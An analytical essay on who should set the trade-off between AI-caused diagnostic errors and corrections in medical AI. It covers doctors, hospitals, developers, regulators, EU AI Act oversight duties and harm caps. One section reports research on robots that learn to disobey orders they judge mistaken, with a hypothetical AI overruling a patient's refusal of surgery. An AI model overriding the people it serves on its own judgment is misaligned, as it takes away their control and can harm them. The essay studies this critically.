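Three decisions shape the balance, and different people can make them. The first is what information the AI receives, which determines the available trade-offs between preventing errors and enabling corrections. The second is which of those trade-offs to use, and the third is who may change that choice later. OpenAI made all three decisions for its code reviewer. It let the AI read the whole codebase, set a high default threshold for comments, and allowed programmers to change that threshold with written instructions.

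*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that people with different values should choose different decision thresholds but use the same information. The paper separates the algorithm that predicts an outcome from the rule that turns predictions into decisions. In its model, a planner who wants more equal results for two groups should change only the rule, by lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group, and still train the algorithm on all the data she has. Even biased data help if they contain some signal, because she can adjust the predictions for what she believes about the bias. By the same reasoning, a hospital that especially fears AI-induced errors should raise its threshold rather than buy an AI that uses less information.

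### The person who decides

In Noorani and colleagues' method for conversations, the user defines harm and sets the limits on both kinds of error. They reason that people, not AI systems, are accountable for decisions. People also choose whether to consult an AI, and they have little reason to use one that spoils their good judgments. A doctor may also know things a distant official does not, such as how unusual a patient is.

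The main objection to letting doctors choose the balance is that they don't bear the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. They may also misjudge their own accuracy. People in Agarwal and colleagues' study, for example, overestimated the precision of their own information. Suppose a doctor who is right 90% of the time believes the figure is 97%, and chooses the threshold that would be most accurate if that were true, for an AI with d = 1.5. The AI then corrects 6% of the doctor's errors instead of 24%, and the net gain falls from about 12 right answers per 1,000 cases to 5.

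Individual choice is also hard to implement. In Noorani and colleagues' shape-counting study, the researchers set the limits, and each version of the algorithm adjusted its thresholds using the conversations of everyone assigned to it. A 5% limit therefore applied to the group's conversations together, and one participant could have lost more right answers than another. A hospital that let each doctor choose a limit would have to adjust the thresholds for each doctor separately, and the guarantee would be loose until that doctor had completed hundreds of conversations.

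### The person affected

Both kinds of error harm patients, and patients weigh those harms differently. In the German breast screening programme, accepted alerts led to about 1.7 needless recalls for each cancer found. One woman might accept ten needless recalls to find one more cancer, while another might worry more about being treated for an early growth that would never have become invasive. A screening programme could let each woman choose from several thresholds.

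But she would need to understand what she was choosing, and people's answers can depend on how the question is worded. Her choice also affects other patients, because unnecessary recalls take up appointments that someone else may need.

In other settings, the people affected want opposite things. Every line call in tennis helps one player and hurts the other, so neither can choose the threshold for a particular ball. They could still agree on a threshold before the match, when neither knows whom it will favour. Such an agreement is harder to arrange between a defendant who wants release and the unknown people the defendant might harm.

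### The institution

A hospital sees enough cases to measure a threshold's effects, whereas a single doctor may take a long time to collect the 299 right answers needed for a reliable 1% harm cap. The hospital also controls the staff and time available for acting on alerts. Penda could relax its alert rules, improve the software and coach its staff, which no clinician could have done alone.

But institutions have interests of their own. Rambachan and colleagues cite research by Obermeyer and others on a healthcare algorithm that predicted the cost of caring for patients instead of their health. Cost mattered to the provider, but using it as the target produced large racial disparities. A hospital might worry more about lawsuits over diagnostic errors its AI caused than about missed corrections that nobody notices, and so set a higher threshold than its patients would want.

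One safeguard would let the hospital choose its operating point but require that point to be on the frontier. Wilms and Heitz explain that courts in discrimination cases may ask whether a decision maker could have achieved the same goal with less inequality. A regulator could similarly ask whether another rule would have corrected as many errors with less harm. Because the frontier does not depend on how engineers build the software, a hospital could not blame a poor result on its training method.

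### The developer

Developers often choose the threshold, as Vara did for its safety net in Germany. They know the AI best and can test it on data from many hospitals. They usually know less about its users, and a default that suits specialists will leave many errors by trainees uncorrected.

A long-standing argument in the philosophy of science suggests that choosing the threshold cannot be a purely technical matter. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is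 called inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A developer could likewise supply a calibrated probability for each case and let the hospital set the threshold, much as Rambachan and colleagues separate prediction from decision. But Rudner had already answered that stating a probability also means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure.

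Heather Douglas extended his argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion. In a study of the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours risks a false alarm about dioxin, and leaving them out risks missing a real danger.

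People who label training data for a medical AI face similar choices. They must decide, for example, whether ductal carcinoma in situ, the early form that may never become invasive, counts as cancer. Their decision determines whether an alert that finds it is a correction or leads to a needless recall. More than half of the additional cancers in the German study were of this kind, so the choice of label could change the results more than a small change in the threshold would. A hospital that sets its own threshold still inherits these judgments and needs to know what they were.

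### Regulators and legislatures

A legislature can protect people who have no influence over a hospital or developer, and the public can hold it accountable for the balance it chooses. But a single cap on harm implies different weights for different doctors and AI systems, and officials, who are removed from individual cases, may not know enough to adjust it.

Rambachan and colleagues analyse this lack of knowledge in hiring. Letting employers use more facts about applicants helps them predict productivity, but it also gives prejudiced employers more excuses to reject a disadvantaged group. When people make the hiring decisions, the regulator can't eliminate discrimination without barring employers from using some useful information. If employers use algorithms and must disclose the data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can require employers in the same situation to hire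 by the same rule. In their model, discrimination then falls to zero, even though employers may use any characteristic that predicts productivity.

The result assumes that the regulator and the employers agree on what makes a good employee. For medical AI, that would mean agreeing on what counts as a correct diagnosis. The result also requires a regulator who can understand everything firms disclose.

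In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a complex model. If the best models are complex and the firm's interests are not too far from the regulator's, allowing only models simple enough to be fully transparent sacrifices too much performance. General-purpose explanations also tend to work badly, because they describe how a model behaves on average. Audits work better when they target the likely conflict of interest, such as excess false positives or racial disparities. In consumer lending data, Blattner and colleagues found that complex models with targeted audits outperformed simple, transparent ones.

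To audit a harm cap, an inspector could collect cases that doctors got right without the AI and count how many of those answers the AI would have changed. The inspector would not need to understand how the AI works.

### Regulating what the AI may know

A regulator who can't choose a hospital's algorithm may still control its inputs. Liang and colleagues model a regulator who can ban an input, make it less precise or add noise to it. Another party, who cares only about accuracy, then chooses the algorithm. The regulator may also care about equality between two groups. Liang and colleagues cite a 1997 case in which administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to influence law school admissions by giving the admissions committee ranges instead of exact test scores.

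For yes-or-no decisions, this regulator can achieve any point on the frontier that the other party finds at least as good as having no information. It does this by reducing all the inputs to a single recommendation, which the other party follows because ignoring it would be less accurate.

The same approach could limit harm. Suppose doctors are right 90% of the time, the AI has d = 1.5, and the hospital wants only to maximise accuracy. A regulator who wants a harm rate of 0.1% could show the hospital only a flag that appears when the AI's signal exceeds 3.09. The flag is 56 times as likely when a doctor is wrong as when a doctor is right. Overruling improves accuracy when this ratio is above 9, so the hospital overrules the doctor whenever the flag appears.

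A regulator who wanted more corrections, even at a harm rate of 5%, would have to set the flag at 1.645. The ratio would then be 8.8, and the hospital would ignore the flag. By controlling inputs, a regulator can make this hospital more cautious, but can't get it to accept a net loss of accuracy.

Banning an input is cruder. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, half the patients in each of two groups need treatment. A test is always right for Red patients but right only 60% of the time for Blue patients. The error rates are 0% and 40% with the test, and 50% for both groups without it. A regulator who cares only about equality, and can't treat the groups' results differently, would ban the test. If the regulator can see each patient's group, it can instead add noise to Red patients' results until they are also right only 60% of the time. Both error rates are then 40%, so even this regulator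 does better without a ban.

Liang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When group identity is available, banning another input makes every regulator worse off, however they balance accuracy against equality, if that input would change the best decision for some members of the group that starts with the higher error rate. If the groups start with equal error rates, the input must change the best decision for some members of both. They also show that, apart from some borderline cases, banning group identity itself makes every regulator worse off if each group has a lower error rate than the other under its own best rule. Either ban stops the regulator from adjusting information separately for each group.

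These theorems concern groups the regulator can identify, whereas nobody knows in advance which of a doctor's answers are right. But a ban can be a poor way to limit harm here too. Suppose a blood test raises the AI's d from 1.5 to 2.5, and the hospital always uses the most accurate threshold.

| Policy | Harm rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses the blood test | 1.7% | 64% |
| Regulator bans the test | 1.3% | 24% |
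| AI uses the test under a 1.3% harm cap | 1.3% | 61% |

The ban and the cap reduce harm equally, but the ban gives up more than half of the corrections.

### An AI that infers what people want

The AI itself could set the balance by working out people's preferences from their behaviour. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examined when this serves people better than obedience. In their model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action has several features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a bad order. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to

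exp(value of the action / β),

where a larger β means more mistakes. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best.

If the robot's model of the person is correct, a robot that estimates the weights in the best way never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. Always obeying is best only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best actions available. When a person makes more mistakes, the robot takes longer to learn what they want but eventually gains more from disobeying them.

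An AI could use this approach to choose a threshold. If a hospital's departments set thresholds that imply weights of 1, 1.2 and 6, the AI might infer that the hospital wants a weight of about 1 and that the 6 is a mistake.

But the department that chose 6 may have had a good reason that the AI doesn't know about. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something people care about disobeys too often, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose an AI compares treatments only by survival and assumes that everyone wants more of it. A patient refuses an operation that would raise his chance of survival from 90% to 92% but leave him unable to speak. His refusal doesn't fit the AI's assumption, so the AI treats it as an error. If the AI overruled him, it would count this as a correction even though he would consider it harm.

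Including irrelevant features was safer. In the simulations, a robot whose model had irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys a person's first ten orders, and for each one it checks what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. With only one order to explain, a robot that picks the best-fitting weights should nearly always agree with it. If the robot often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and worsened them only slightly when none were. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves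 when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

Even with a perfect model, someone must decide whose preferences the AI should learn. If it learns from doctors' orders, it learns what doctors want, and patients can raise the same objection they would if doctors chose the threshold directly.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems but does not set a balance between the two errors. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, with safeguards that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or reverse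 that output.

An AI that changes doctors' diagnoses must therefore leave someone able to change them back. But an AI could meet this requirement whether it comments on almost no cases or on every case, and whatever its harm and correction rates.

*Article 14* is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there can be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Here legislators did favour preventing action on wrong matches, at the risk of missing more correct ones.

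These duties do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The listed uses include employment and credit assessment, and the regulated products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

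One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Developers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Standards committees may therefore decide much of what counts as adequate oversight.

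*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, since a system's design and the setting in which people use it can also cause over-reliance. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness of a bias. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says an overseer's powers include adjusting an AI's risk settings, but warns that too many people see oversight as a panacea.

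In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as an AI that reads mammograms.

For software that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer normally proposes the threshold and provides evidence of how well the software performs. Changing the threshold later requires a new review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised a plan for such changes. Neither the exemption nor the review process sets a general cap on the harm rate.

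### A public limit with local choice

No candidate has both the knowledge and the right incentives to make every decision, so several could share the decisions. A public body could set a harm cap, and each hospital could choose thresholds that keep it under the cap. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish which stage of an algorithm's development and use a rule targets from when officials check compliance. They think rules aimed at the middle of this process can avoid the rigidity of rules set in advance and the bluntness of rules applied afterwards. A harm cap could work this way if hospitals tested the finished AI on their own past cases before using it.

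Suppose a hospital handles 1,000 cases. Trainees, who are right 75% of the time, take 200 of them, and experienced doctors, who are right 90% of the time, take the other 800. Without an AI, they get 870 right. The hospital has an AI with d = 1.5 and wants as many right answers as possible. The table compares a 1% cap on each group separately with a 1% cap on the hospital as a whole.

| Arrangement | Right answers spoiled | Errors corrected | Net change |
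|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 44 | +24 |
| 1% cap for each group of doctors | 9 | 27 | +18 |
| 1% cap for the whole hospital | 9 | 30 | +21 |

If one cap covers the whole hospital, the AI can overrule trainees more often, because they are more likely to be wrong. Harm stays the same, and three more patients get a correct diagnosis. The hospital also needs only one set of past cases to check the cap, instead of one for each group.

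However, the whole-hospital cap affects trainees' and experienced doctors' patients differently. Trainees' harm rate rises from 1% to 3.3%, but their patients benefit overall because the AI's net gain for them rises from 44 to 67 right answers per 1,000 cases. For experienced doctors' patients, the net gain falls from about 11 to 10. A public body could accept this trade-off or limit how far harm rates may differ, but it should not leave the decision entirely to a hospital that reports only its average.

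Doctors and patients could have some choice too. If doctors could ask for a higher threshold but not a lower one, the hospital would stay within the cap. But an overconfident doctor could then block most corrections. To limit this, the hospital could show doctors how often the AI would have been right to overrule them, and require a reason for any threshold that would prevent many more corrections. Patients could make a similar request when the choice doesn't use up care that others need.

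A harm cap alone also gives a hospital no duty to correct anything, since it can comply by switching the AI off. Adding a minimum correction rate could make the requirements impossible to meet if the AI's evidence is too weak. That problem doesn't arise if the hospital must instead show that no available rule for using the AI would correct more errors with the same harm, though a hospital with the AI switched off would then have to explain why it used none of its harm allowance.

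Someone must also review the cap when the technology changes, because keeping the same cap with a better AI can imply giving harm more weight than before. The hospital can choose new thresholds within the cap, but the public body would have to decide whether to raise the cap.
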